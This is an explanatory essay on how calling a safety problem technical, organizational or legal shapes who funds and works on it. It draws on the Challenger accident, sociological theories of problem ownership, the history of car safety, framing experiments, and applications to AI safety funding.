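# How calling a safety problem technical, organizational or legal affects who funds it and who works on it

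## One failure, three descriptions

When a complicated system fails and hurts people, there is usually more than one true account of what went wrong. The failure can be described as a defect in a machine, a fault in how an organization works, or a gap in the law. Choosing among these accounts is a form of framing, which means describing a problem so that one cause, and so one kind of remedy, stands out. The choice matters for safety if it changes who pays for a remedy, who gets hired and what academics study, but much less if people with money and skills simply describe each problem to suit what they already have. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now argue over this choice, but it is easier to see in an older accident that investigators, auditors and a judge all recorded in detail.

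### The Challenger accident

On January 28, 1986, the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket motors. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint against hot gas. At ignition the gap in the joint widened slightly, over about six tenths of a second, and the rings had to spring back into shape fast enough to fill it. Cold rubber springs back slowly. A compressed ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F, and the coldest part of the joint that morning was at about 28°F. There had been warning signs on earlier flights. The rings had shown heat damage or leakage in four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and in every colder launch.

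On this description, the remedy is a better joint, and the people qualified to design it are engineers who understand seals. The commission asked for a redesign overseen by a committee from the National Research Council, an independent scientific body. Morton Thiokol, the company that had made the faulty joint, did much of the work. GAO's *Space Shuttle Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), an audit for Congress, put the cost of redesign and recovery at $505.1 million, including the accident investigation and replacement hardware. NASA agreed to reimburse Thiokol for all of it but to pay it no profit.

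That last detail came out of a dispute over how to classify the redesign. NASA ordered it through a "technical directive" instead of a contract change. An official told GAO that this meant NASA was treating the old joint as a defect that had never met its specification. The contract let NASA reimburse the cost of correcting defects without adding a fee. Thiokol held that the redesign was new work outside the original contract, which would have earned it a fee on top of its costs. NASA paid a fee of roughly 6 percent on Thiokol's other work in the months after the accident. At that rate, the fee on the redesign would have been about $30 million.

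The commission also gave an organizational explanation, which it called a contributing cause. On the evening before launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol's managers reversed that advice, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the advice or the engineers' continuing objections. A NASA project manager had waived a launch constraint arising from O-ring damage for six flights in a row, and the manager's superiors did not know this either. The commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the evening's teleconference.

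The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, starts the story much earlier, when NASA won approval for the shuttle by convincing Congress that it would more or less pay its own way by carrying cargo regularly. The schedule then came to govern engineering decisions, and NASA would not delay a flight unless data clearly showed that a part threatened it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what followed. Engineers patched the O-ring problem, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

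A better seal does nothing about that. The commission's organizational remedies included a program manager with real control over money and work, a safety office independent of the flight programs and reporting to the head of NASA, and a flight rate that the agency's resources could support. This work calls for managers, safety officials and astronauts. If Vaughan is right about the origins, it also calls for Congress and the White House, since they set the terms of the bargain. NASA has to spend money on staff and fly less often, and the expense is much harder to measure than the cost of a joint. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blames Shuttle Disaster on Poor Design, Management* reported that the commission had put its foremost emphasis on renovating NASA's management. Yet the money that is easy to trace went into hardware. Hardware costs more than reorganizing, so spending alone is a poor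 guide to what anyone believed the problem was.

In legal terms, the accident raises the question of who owed a duty to whom, and who must pay for breaching it. Lawyers and judges become the people qualified to answer, and the usual remedy is money. Four of the seven families settled for more than $750,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*. Thiokol paid 60 percent, and neither Thiokol nor the government admitted liability. The family of the astronaut Ronald McNair sued instead, and their case drew on both the technical and organizational descriptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Astronaut McNair's Family Sues Maker of Challenger Boosters* reports that the filing alleged negligent design and manufacture, and that the family's lawyer said four vice presidents had overridden their engineers.

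Whether a victim's family could sue the government depended on the victim's employer, not on the cause of the accident. *Families of 3 Challenger dead to receive nothing from U.S* (1988), an Associated Press story in the University Daily Kansan, reported that only the families of the two crew members from outside government could sue. The pilot, Michael Smith, was a naval officer on loan to NASA. In *Smith v. Morton Thiokol, Inc*, Judge Fawsett (1988) therefore dismissed his widow Jane Smith's claims against the United States under a rule that bars suits over deaths in military service. Jane Smith had also asked the court to bar Thiokol from further shuttle work. The judge dismissed that request for lack of standing, meaning that she had not shown a right to bring it.

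NASA had legal options of its own but mostly declined them. The contract let NASA cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million for a lost shuttle if it could show that the joint fell short of specification. NASA's lawyers expected Thiokol to answer that NASA had accepted the design, had flown it outside its temperature limits, and had pressed for a recommendation to launch while the two were negotiating the next contract. NASA settled, and Thiokol gave up $10 million "voluntarily" on condition that NASA would not formally find it responsible. GAO found that the maximum fee on the contract still rose from $84.4 million to $86 million. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had argued against the launch, called the outcome "zero accountability" and expected the company to recover its lost profit once production resumed. GAO's figures support him on the total, but they also show that the estimated cost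 of the work more than doubled, so the maximum fee fell from about 14 percent of cost to about 6 percent.

### What the labels mean

A safety problem is technical if people look for the remedy in the design of the system itself, such as its code, training or hardware. It is organizational if they look to how an institution manages, rewards, informs and checks its people, and legal if they look to duties, liability, enforcement or the courts. These definitions are based on the remedy because sorting failures by cause does not work very well. For example, one sentence in the commission's history of the booster gives both technical and organizational causes: the trouble began with a faulty joint and grew as managers failed to recognize it, then failed to fix it, then accepted it as a flight risk.

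The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after falling foam insulation led to the loss of a second shuttle, concluded that neither the foam nor the O-ring joint was the single cause of its accident. The pattern extends well beyond NASA. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner and persuaded regulators with evidence from a military aircraft in which the subsystem worked differently. That case combines faults in design, management and regulation. Disasters big enough to get an inquiry are a skewed sample, and many small software bugs are probably only technical problems. But more than one label will usually fit a failure serious enough to attract funders, and those who choose a label are mostly choosing a remedy.

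The labels still aren't arbitrary, because reorganizing NASA would not have made cold rubber spring back faster. Someone had to fix the joint whatever else NASA did, and the open question was how much else to do.

### AI safety for a newcomer

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as research to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but notes that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. Much of this work falls into four areas. Alignment research tries to make a system's goals and behavior match what people want. Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. Evaluations test what a system can do, including whether it will produce something harmful. Governance work is research and advocacy on the laws, standards and institutions that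 direct AI development.

Foundations make grants for safety work, some of them for field-building, which means training, fellowships, events and shared infrastructure. Governments fund research and run testing institutes. Investors buy stakes in companies that sell safety products, and AI companies employ their own safety staff. Alignment and interpretability fit the technical label fairly well, and much governance work fits the legal one. Evaluations partly fit both, because running a test is engineering but deciding what a company must do after failing it is not.

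Kroll and colleagues, who argue for treating AI through system safety (the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, management included), give the example of a model for choosing which patients should get extra care. The model used past spending to estimate how sick people were. Black patients in the United States have less spent on them for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A technical response could employ a data scientist to train the model to predict illness instead of cost. An organizational response could require a reviewer from outside the development team to question such choices before a hospital relies on the model, with the power to reject them. A legal response could make the seller liable for discriminatory results, which would require a lawyer.

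### The claim and its rivals

The claim that labels matter has three steps:

1. A label changes which remedy people prefer.
2. The preferred remedy changes who counts as competent.
3. Money and jobs then go to those people.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini assert something close to the middle step when they write that the boundaries of a field affect whom outsiders treat as its experts, and sociologists have theories about which groups win the authority to define a public problem. A suggestive parallel for the effect on funding comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which found that NASA's official risk classifications limited the action taken and the resources spent on O-rings and foam. In 1985 engineers realized that they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work made little progress because the official definition of the risk made it look minor. Those classifications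 ranked risks by severity, though, not by whether they were technical or organizational. The board also judged the tight schedule and budget equally influential.

In the Challenger case, calling the joint a defect cut Thiokol's profit but left the work with Thiokol. Jane Smith tried to move the work elsewhere by asking for the company to be barred, but her request failed because she lacked standing. A company that already holds a contract can apparently keep the work even when the description of the problem changes considerably.

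A rival claim is that the causation runs the other way, and available money, skills and interests decide how a problem gets labelled. The argument over the redesign fits this claim well, since NASA and Thiokol each favored the label that was better for its own budget. But NASA may also have been right about the specification, and its lawyers thought they could prove it. Because a self-serving label can still be accurate, the claim is hard to confirm from motives alone.

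The other rival explanation is tractability, meaning how much progress can be expected from an added unit of money or work. Engineers know how to redesign and test a joint, but nobody has an equally dependable method for changing an agency's habits. Sensible funders would then pay for the joint, everyone would talk about it, and the label would have had no effect. Later events at NASA seem to support this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had made many of the management changes recommended after Challenger, that later management decisions had undone them, and that the causes of the institutional failure remained 17 years later. But the board also blamed government pressure and staff cuts that reduced oversight of contractors. A remedy that nobody keeps paying for will look intractable whether or not it is, so tractability is partly a product of earlier funding, which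 makes it the harder of the two rival explanations to rule out.

A change of label would separate these accounts if the available money, the supply of skilled people and the expected return on the work all stayed the same. If preferences, hiring and funding then shifted toward the new remedy, the label would be the cause. An experimenter can test the first step by giving people identical facts under different descriptions, since neither rival account predicts that their preferences will differ. Outside the laboratory, the best available clue is the order of events. On the three-step account, a new description comes first, and grants and job advertisements follow without any new pool of money or new technique in between. Under reverse causation, the money or the trained people arrive first and the descriptions adjust to them. If tractability is the driver, label and funding both change after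 someone shows that a method works, and two problems with the same expected return attract similar sums whatever they are called. Evidence that technical labels and technical funding rise together fits all three accounts, so it can't decide between them.

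## Theories of who comes to own a problem

A label can affect funding only if somebody gains authority from it, and sociologists and political scientists have several theories of how that happens. Car crashes are a useful example for comparing these theories. When a drunk driver is killed by hitting the steering column, an investigator can blame the drinking, the column, the road, or the town's lack of other ways to get home from a bar.

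In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield asked why Americans blamed car crashes so firmly on drinking. His explanation was based on problem ownership, a group's accepted authority to say what a public problem is and how to deal with it. Gusfield distinguished causal responsibility (what caused the harm) from political responsibility (who has to do something about it), and the owner of a problem decides both. Researchers counted crashes as "alcohol-involved" when a driver had been drinking, which readers easily take to mean that alcohol caused the crash. Lawmakers then treated the drinking driver as a public menace, yet judges were usually lenient with offenders, and a conviction carried little stigma. This contrast is good evidence that the official account was partly a public show of morality. Gusfield did not deny that alcohol contributes to crashes.

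A safety problem can also belong to the designer of a system. Under Vision Zero, a road-safety policy that began in Sweden, the road's designer bears ultimate responsibility for safety, as *Visualization and Analysis of Global Vision Zero Studies and Policy Orientation* explains. When drivers break the law, that is then a reason to change the road, for example by building a speed hump.

Owning a problem can bring in money. In one year of the early 1980s, according to The New York Review of Books, American state legislators introduced almost four hundred bills on drunk driving, proposing measures such as mandatory jail terms and stiffer fines. Congress offered grants to states that adopted a prescribed set of punishments. But money also influences how a problem is described. *Drink, but don't drive?*, a review of the alcohol industry's part in road safety, found that the industry recruits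 scientists, funds research and joins safety partnerships. Alcohol companies presumably prefer to attribute drunk driving to reckless drivers rather than to how much people drink in general.

Gusfield explains how a group keeps a problem better than he explains how it loses one. The political scientist Deborah Stone took up the second question in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). Her four kinds of causal story, also covered in the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, differ in how much human choice they involve. In an accidental story, the harm comes from fate or bad luck. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused it, like a company that chose profit over pollution control. In an inadvertent story, the harm is an unforeseen side effect of a deliberate act. In a mechanical story, it comes from a machine, or a person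 behaving like one, carrying out somebody else's design.

A campaigner who persuades people that a harm was not an accident gains someone to blame, since nobody owes anything for bad luck. Stone argued that a successful story about the cause also gives particular people the authority to fix the problem. Disputes over blame are sharper because people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* points out that people blame one party less when they find another to blame, although two parties can both be fully responsible. Experiments on news reports of traffic crashes test this part of the theory directly.

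### Professions and their borders

Even when a carmaker is blamed for a safety problem, the work of dealing with it could go to engineers, doctors or lawyers. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, an accepted right to do a certain kind of work. Their members claim it by diagnosing, reasoning about and treating cases. Whoever controls the diagnosis can steer cases toward treatments that only they offer. Most work already belongs to some profession, so one profession usually gains work when another loses it or gives it up. In Abbott's example, the clergy in the United States dealt with everyday unhappiness for much of the nineteenth century, until neurologists and then psychiatrists redefined it as a medical problem.

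*Community Mobilization and the Framing of Alcohol-Related Problems* describes a similar change for alcohol. After the Second World War, the view of alcoholism as a disease became dominant in the United States, and treatment became the main policy response. But in Abbott's theory a label has limited power, because rivals can attack a profession whose treatments keep failing.

Professions also have to persuade outsiders that their rivals don't count as experts. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary-work. Scientists emphasize different features of science depending on whom they want to exclude. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money and university posts for scientists, and both the clergy and engineers were obstacles. He presented science as useful and based on observed fact when arguing against the clergy,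 but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers, many of them self-taught, who had built steam engines and telegraphs.

That second description helped with funding. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists would profit from useful research and could pay for it themselves, so only research with no buyer needed government money. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, because science is both practical and theoretical.

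Whether the campaign worked is less clear. Gieryn suggests that it did, and notes that British public spending on civil research reached £2 million by 1914, or 3.6 percent of all civil spending. By then Tyndall had been dead for two decades, and industrial growth provided other reasons to fund science. Tyndall's own attempt to take over some engineering work failed. As scientific adviser on lighthouses to the Board of Trade, a government department, Tyndall called for more fundamental research. The board followed its engineers, who already held senior posts and kept the work, as Thiokol did with the shuttle's joint. Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

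Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that researchers who study AI safety, AI fairness, and AI systems that work closely with people similarly claim authority over social problems by presenting them as technically tractable. Safety researchers, for example, ask whether a machine's objective matches what people want, and have turned that question into a mathematical problem using game theory. They base this argument on a reading of research agendas, which offers little evidence about whether the claims brought in money.

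### The case for the technological fix

The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought that handing social problems to engineers was often a good idea. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory known for nuclear research. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, credits him with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965. It means a device or design change offered in place of a change in behaviour, institutions or law.

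In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) compares solutions by how many people have to change their minds. The contraceptive pill works only if each user stays motivated every day, while an intrauterine device requires one decision. Persuading millions of people to drive carefully is slow and uncertain, so he praises the lawyer Ralph Nader for seeing that a safer car would reduce deaths more quickly, and probably more surely, than a campaign to improve driving.

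Weinberg acknowledged that a neat technical solution often draws attention to the problem it solves, and he doubted that people would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available. He also recommended that the government start from the means it had and put its laboratories to work on social problems, because the laboratories already existed and were "technologically, not socially oriented."

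Oak Ridge stood to benefit because it was doing research on desalination, and Weinberg estimated that $4 billion a year would build enough nuclear desalination plants to feed more than ten million additional people each year. He expected huge plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Many dry coasts now have desalination plants, but very few are nuclear. Like Tyndall, Weinberg adjusted his message to the audience, and he was more careful about feasibility with social scientists than with engineering graduates. But he conceded that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another and that technology would never replace social engineering.

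### From bad drivers to dangerous cars

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. Carmakers had blamed drivers for years, according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, and pointed to a National Safety Council estimate that careless driving caused 85 percent of accidents. Even if that figure was right, it did not show which remedy would save the most lives. If a campaign prevented one careless crash in ten, it would prevent 8.5 percent of all crashes. A redesigned interior that made every crash 20 percent less likely to kill, whoever was at fault, would save more than twice as many lives.

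In Stone's terms, Nader turned an inadvertent harm by drivers into a knowing choice by manufacturers, who had put styling and cost ahead of safety. He also attacked the problem's owners, charging that the President's Committee for Traffic Safety was "little more than a private-interest ..." (quoted in Pop History Dig). Joan Claybrook, an ally of Nader who later ran the federal auto safety agency, told PBS in 2001 that the industry helped create such groups whenever pressure for regulation built up. Nader and Claybrook were both parties to the fight, but the Berkeley Media Studies Group, a public health organization, similarly describes a traffic safety movement controlled by domestic carmakers and highway builders (BMSG 2004).

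In September 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which set up federal safety standards for cars. The agency that enforced them became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its first head, William Haddon, was a physician who had studied crash injuries as a public health problem. The new label therefore gave authority to engineers and injury researchers, as the three-step account predicts, though it took a law to make carmakers listen to them.

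The budgets fit the theory less well. The Highway Safety Act, signed the same day, offered states grants for work such as driver education and licensing, and Congress authorized several times as much for those grants as for the vehicle standards. Funding therefore grew for the old description of the problem, driver behavior, as well as for the new one, vehicle design. The new owners also lacked full control. An NCJRS (a US government library service) abstract of a history of auto safety says that by the end of 1974 the agency had no strategy for bringing passive restraints, such as air bags, to market. General Motors then joined other carmakers in defeating a rule that would have required them.

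Several other causes were at work before Nader's book:

- Road deaths had risen 29 percent since 1961, as Time reported, although deaths per mile had fallen by two-thirds since the 1930s.
- BMSG attributes policymakers' new interest in car design to persistent increases in injuries and the failure of "drive safely" slogans.
- Researchers had already begun to study how cars injure people in crashes. Nader (2021) recalls that no engineering schools, traffic safety councils or laws focused on the vehicle, but also remembers finding, as a student, a project at the insurer Liberty Mutual.

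General Motors then hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and the scandal brought Nader national attention.

The best evidence of how much the description mattered may be that Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, had already used it in "Epidemic on the Highways" in 1959, and no comparable law followed. The description probably explains why Congress regulated cars instead of just paying for more driver training, while the rising deaths and the scandal probably explain much of the timing. The case doesn't fit simple reverse causation, in which the group with the most money decides how a problem is described, because the carmakers had far more money than their critics and still lost the vote. It does fit a weaker version, because crash researchers were already working on the problem before the campaign and supplied its technical case.

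Road deaths in the United States dropped by about a sixth in 1974, one of their sharpest falls, when an oil embargo reduced driving and the country adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. For years, some people had favored driver education and others had favored technical cures such as redesigned cars, but neither produced this decline. The editorial *The Humility Factor* found a humbling lesson in it.

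### What a funder can buy

Economic incentives are a reason to expect a bias toward technical labels even if the framing misleads nobody. To attract investors, a company needs a product that it can sell and can stop competitors from copying. A safety device can meet both conditions. But a hospital can give its safety officer the power to stop an operation without buying anything, and other hospitals can copy the rule for free.

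Suppose a device and an organizational reform each cost $5 million to develop. The device prevents $100 million of harm and the reform prevents $200 million. If the device's maker can charge for a tenth of the benefit, it takes in $10 million and doubles its money. If consultants can charge for only a hundredth of the reform's benefit, they take in $2 million and lose $3 million. Investors will back the device, even if they all believe the problem is mainly organizational. Economists have made a related argument about computer security, where the people who could fix a flaw often don't suffer the harm it causes.

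Governments and foundations could pay for the reform because they don't need a profit, but grant programs usually require projects with a fixed end date and results a reviewer can check. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described problems that fit such programs badly, which they called "wicked", meaning resistant to solution. Work on these problems never reaches a definite end, and no final test shows whether a remedy succeeded. Each problem is also essentially unique, so a remedy that works once may be hard to sell again. Many organizational problems have these traits, since an agency can always slip back into old habits and nobody can rerun its history without the reform. Rittel and Webber added that how people explain a wicked problem determines how they try to resolve it.

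A field's bias toward technical work can grow without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of the applicants in a field sincerely call a problem technical and half call it organizational. If funders accept 30 percent of the technical proposals and 10 percent of the organizational ones, three-quarters of the funded projects will be technical. The people running those projects then train students and review the next round of proposals, which can strengthen the bias.

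Critics use "solutionism" for the habit of proposing solutions without questioning how the problem is defined. Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, argues that funding affects which questions AI safety researchers treat as legitimate or actionable. For example, Pi says that many organizations that evaluate AI systems share funders with the policy institutes that recommend evaluation. Shared funding fits the economic account, but it would also arise if the funders had good reasons to think evaluation worked. Comparing accepted and rejected proposals would help distinguish between these explanations, but Pi's short commentary does not attempt this.

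The economic account has exceptions. Auditors and management consultants sell organizational remedies, and insurers have a reason to support technical or organizational ones because they keep part of the savings. A remedy that can be sold as a product also doesn't always win buyers or industry support. When Ford promoted seat belts in 1956, about one in seven new-car buyers ordered them, and General Motors tried to discourage their use.

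### The objection from tractability

All of these theories face the objection that people call a problem technical when engineers can solve it. Weinberg (1966) says in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, another version of the same address, that the government had to identify a problem as worth solving and solvable before starting a large technical program. The car case gives the objection some support, since slogans had failed before policymakers turned to design, and so do NASA's short-lived management reforms.

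Seat belts were a workable remedy that had to wait until somebody had the authority to require them. Carmakers could install belts in 1956 and customers would buy them, but federal vehicle standards were a decade away. Earlier funding also mattered, because engineers could identify the dangerous parts of a car only after someone had paid for crash research.

This reply shows that tractability isn't enough, but tractability may still matter. Gieryn's history of phrenology, the study of character from bumps on the skull, suggests how much a label can achieve without a sound method. The Edinburgh phrenologist George Combe successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programs in prisons, arguing that inmates should train for jobs that suited the innate abilities phrenologists read from their skulls. But anatomists pushed phrenology out of science, and Combe failed to get a university chair. The anatomists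 had professional reasons to want that result, but they were also right that bumps on the skull don't reveal character. From these cases, I would guess that a good description can get a weak method heard and even funded, though probably not for very long.

### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories can be true at the same time, but they imply different effects when a problem's label changes, and different evidence would count against them.

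| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gusfield: ownership | Official statistics and research keep pointing to the owner's remedy | Spending moves elsewhere while the same group still defines the problem |
| Stone: causal stories | Spending moves after a campaigner turns an apparent accident into somebody's choice | Blame moves but the remedy and spending stay the same |
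| Abbott: jurisdiction | One profession gains work at another's expense | Rival professions all grow after the relabelling |
| Gieryn: boundary-work | Experts describe their field differently to different funders | Their descriptions stay the same whoever has the money |
| Weinberg: technological fix | Fixes win where they reduce the number of people who must change their behaviour | Funders choose persuasion even when a cheap, working device is available |
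| Economic account | Technical bias is strongest among investors and weaker among patient funders who accept results that are hard to measure | All funders favor technical work equally, whatever their constraints |
| Tractability | Money follows proof that a method works, whatever people call the problem | Proven methods go unfunded until somebody relabels the problem |

The car case is some evidence against Abbott's theory, because money for driver programs and vehicle standards grew together, and against the tractability theory, because of the delay over seat belts. Comparing funders could separate the tractability theory from the economic one. If constraints on funders cause the bias toward technical work, a foundation that can wait ten years and accept an unclear result should support more organizational work than a venture capital firm. If technical work has better prospects, both should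 favor it to a similar degree.

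## Experiments on framing, blame and preferred remedies

Nader's campaign coincided with rising road deaths and a scandal, so we can't tell from the history how much effect the new description had by itself. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different accounts. Researchers have run such experiments on traffic crashes, climate policy and AI, although none of the experiments below directly compared technical, organizational and legal labels.

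### Three reports of a crash

In 2019 Tara Goddard and three colleagues published an experiment in which 999 people each read one of three news reports about a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary of the research, reprints the reports. The standard report had the headline "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side", called the event an accident and mentioned the victim's dark clothing. The driver-focused report began "Driver hits, kills pedestrian", called the event a crash and left out the clothing. The third report also focused on the driver but added that this was the city's eighth pedestrian death of the year and that three people had died on the same stretch of road, which had fast traffic and lacked streetlights.

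Readers then divided up the blame, chose a punishment for the driver and rated ways to make roads safer. The driver-focused wording reduced the blame readers placed on the victim by 30 percent. According to Hannigan (2021), the report with context shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road, and its readers were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to street design. Hannigan was writing in *Research*, a news item from Rutgers University, where two of the researchers worked.

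The report with context also contained new facts, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that a label changes the preferred remedy. Someone who learns that three people have died on a dark stretch of road has a good reason to want streetlights, however the reporter phrases the story. The other two reports come closer to giving the same facts in different words, though their details about the clothing differ.

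Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people, a sample that matched the population on age, gender, income and region. Their report with context said that the street had no pedestrian crossing and that drivers often broke the speed limit. Unlike the other two reports, it did not say that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian.

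| Outcome in Germany | Standard report | Driver-focused report | Report with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility given to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility given to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility given to other causes | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's license | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
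| Support a "Safe Walking" campaign for pedestrians | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Prefer a street plan with less parking and fewer collisions | 76.1% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

In both experiments, the driver-focused wording moved blame away from the victim, but the effect in Germany was much smaller, at 4.5 percentage points, or about 9 percent. The German reports never mentioned dark clothing, which may explain some of the gap.

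The results on remedies did not replicate as well. In Germany, the driver-focused wording had no statistically significant effect on support for any of the four safety measures. Adding context increased support for policing and reduced support for the campaign, but the differences on street design and on the street plan were not significant, even though the paper's abstract reports more support for "structural interventions". Context may still affect support for redesign, because support for a safer street design rose by 5.7 points, about as much as the significant increase for policing. However, the group that read the report with context happened to contain fewer supporters of the far-right AfD party (19 percent, compared with 24 and 27 percent in the other groups), and politics could account for some of the differences in support.

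German readers who blamed the driver more shifted more clearly toward legal remedies, such as policing and loss of a license, than toward rebuilding the street. Gusfield distinguishes between who caused a harm and who has to deal with it. A reader can, for example, blame a driver and still think the city should build a crossing. Context also changed what readers meant by "other causes". About 65 percent of the explanations given by readers of the standard report concerned the weather or surroundings, such as darkness. With context, this fell to 26 percent, and more readers mentioned infrastructure or traffic rules.

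### Can an easy fix displace a harder one?

People can understand the cause of a problem and still prefer a weak remedy because it costs them less. Six experiments published in 2019 tested this with climate policy. In the basic version, participants imagined that they were policymakers deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only choose between the tax and doing nothing. Others could also introduce a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without forbidding any, which would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. This second group could choose both policies.

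When the tax was the only option, 70.3 percent of participants supported it. Support fell to 55.0 percent when the nudge was also available. That experiment had only 201 participants, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop ran from 2 to 29 points, but support also fell in all the later experiments, some of which varied the order of the decisions instead of the number of options.

| Experiment | Participants in the whole experiment | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first | Drop in points |
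|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic choice | 201 | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15 |
| Repeat of the basic choice | 800 | 71.9% | 63.4% | 8 |
| Same experiment, with the tax's costs emphasized | (same 800) | 45.5% | 37.7% | 8 |
| Related and unrelated nudges | 802 | 45.1% | 26.0% | 19 |
| Order varied, general public | 1,208 | 60.9% | 42.5% | 18 |
| Order varied, policy school alumni | 641 | 76.3% | 59.0% | 17 |
| Corrective information | 757 | 69.5% | 60.4% | 9 |

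None of the three smallest drops was statistically significant on its own. Pooling the climate results gave an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but well above zero.

A nudge reduced support for the carbon tax only when it addressed the same problem, which suggests that the drop was not due to a general dislike of adopting two policies at once. When the researchers had some participants consider a nudge on a different subject, automatic enrollment in a workplace pension, support for the tax was 44.3 percent, compared with 43.7 percent without the nudge. Considering the pension nudge first did reduce support for another retirement policy, expanding Social Security, from 59.2 to 41.0 percent. Considering the carbon tax first did not reduce support for the nudge that addressed the same problem.

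The policy school alumni are the most relevant group for a question about funders, because 54 percent of them reported a past or present role in public policy. They showed the effect despite their training, and those with policy experience showed a significant drop when the researchers analyzed them separately. The alumni even rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the carbon tax, which economists widely regard as the most effective policy for cutting emissions. However, they were answering a survey and had no budget to spend or voters to face.

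In the final experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would have a small effect because most emissions came from other sources. Support for the tax rose from 60.4 to 71.5 percent, about the level among people who had considered the tax first. Telling participants that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes had a similar effect, raising support to 73.0 percent. Support for the nudge itself stayed at around 80 percent. The effect of the correction somewhat supports the tractability account, since people's preferences changed when they learned how much a remedy would achieve. But false beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because even participants who already knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it when a nudge was available.

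These experiments are the closest test of whether an easy fix displaces a structural one because they held the problem and the tax constant and varied only whether or when the easy option appeared. Like the technological fixes Weinberg described, the nudge has the advantage of working without persuading millions of people to change their minds. However, it changes a default rather than introducing a new device, and the researchers never gave climate change a different label. The experiments showed that an easy remedy can displace a harder one, and a technical label might have the same effect by bringing an easy remedy to mind.

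### Later tests of displacement

Chater and Loewenstein (2022), themselves behavioral scientists, argued in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* that researchers in their field who study ways to change individuals should consider whether this work reduces support for changing the system around those individuals.

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, tested a version of this argument in two experiments with 1,800 people in total, covering climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individual behavior, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual behavior were more likely to propose policies of the same kind, to hold individuals responsible, and to donate to an organization that educates individuals rather than one that seeks systemic reform. Of the studies described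 here, this is the only one known to have measured where participants sent money. It suggests that a description can influence funding without any change in the donor's wealth or skills, though donating in an experiment is very different from allocating money through a grant program.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from two experiments. In the first, 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia rated ten climate policies. Depending on the group, eight of the ten were individual, eight were systemic, or the two types were equally common. In the second, a stronger version, about 625 Australian adults saw eight policies of a single type or took a science quiz instead. Participants in every group consistently supported systemic policies and gave more responsibility to the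 government than to individuals.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. The Iranian and Australian student samples had only about 100 people in each group. By my calculation, a test of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss the 0.30 found in the carbon tax experiments. The larger Australian experiment had about 208 in each group, just enough to detect an effect that size. The task was also different, because participants rated a list of solutions and later answered questions about policy but never had to decide on a tax with an easier option offered alongside it.

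Earlier results were also mixed. Ghasemi and colleagues describe one experiment in which recalling past environmental actions made people less supportive of a carbon tax, but reflecting on how those actions fitted their values reversed the effect. I think displacement occurs when people are offered an easy remedy for the same decision and it looks good enough, but just hearing about individual solutions causes it much less reliably.

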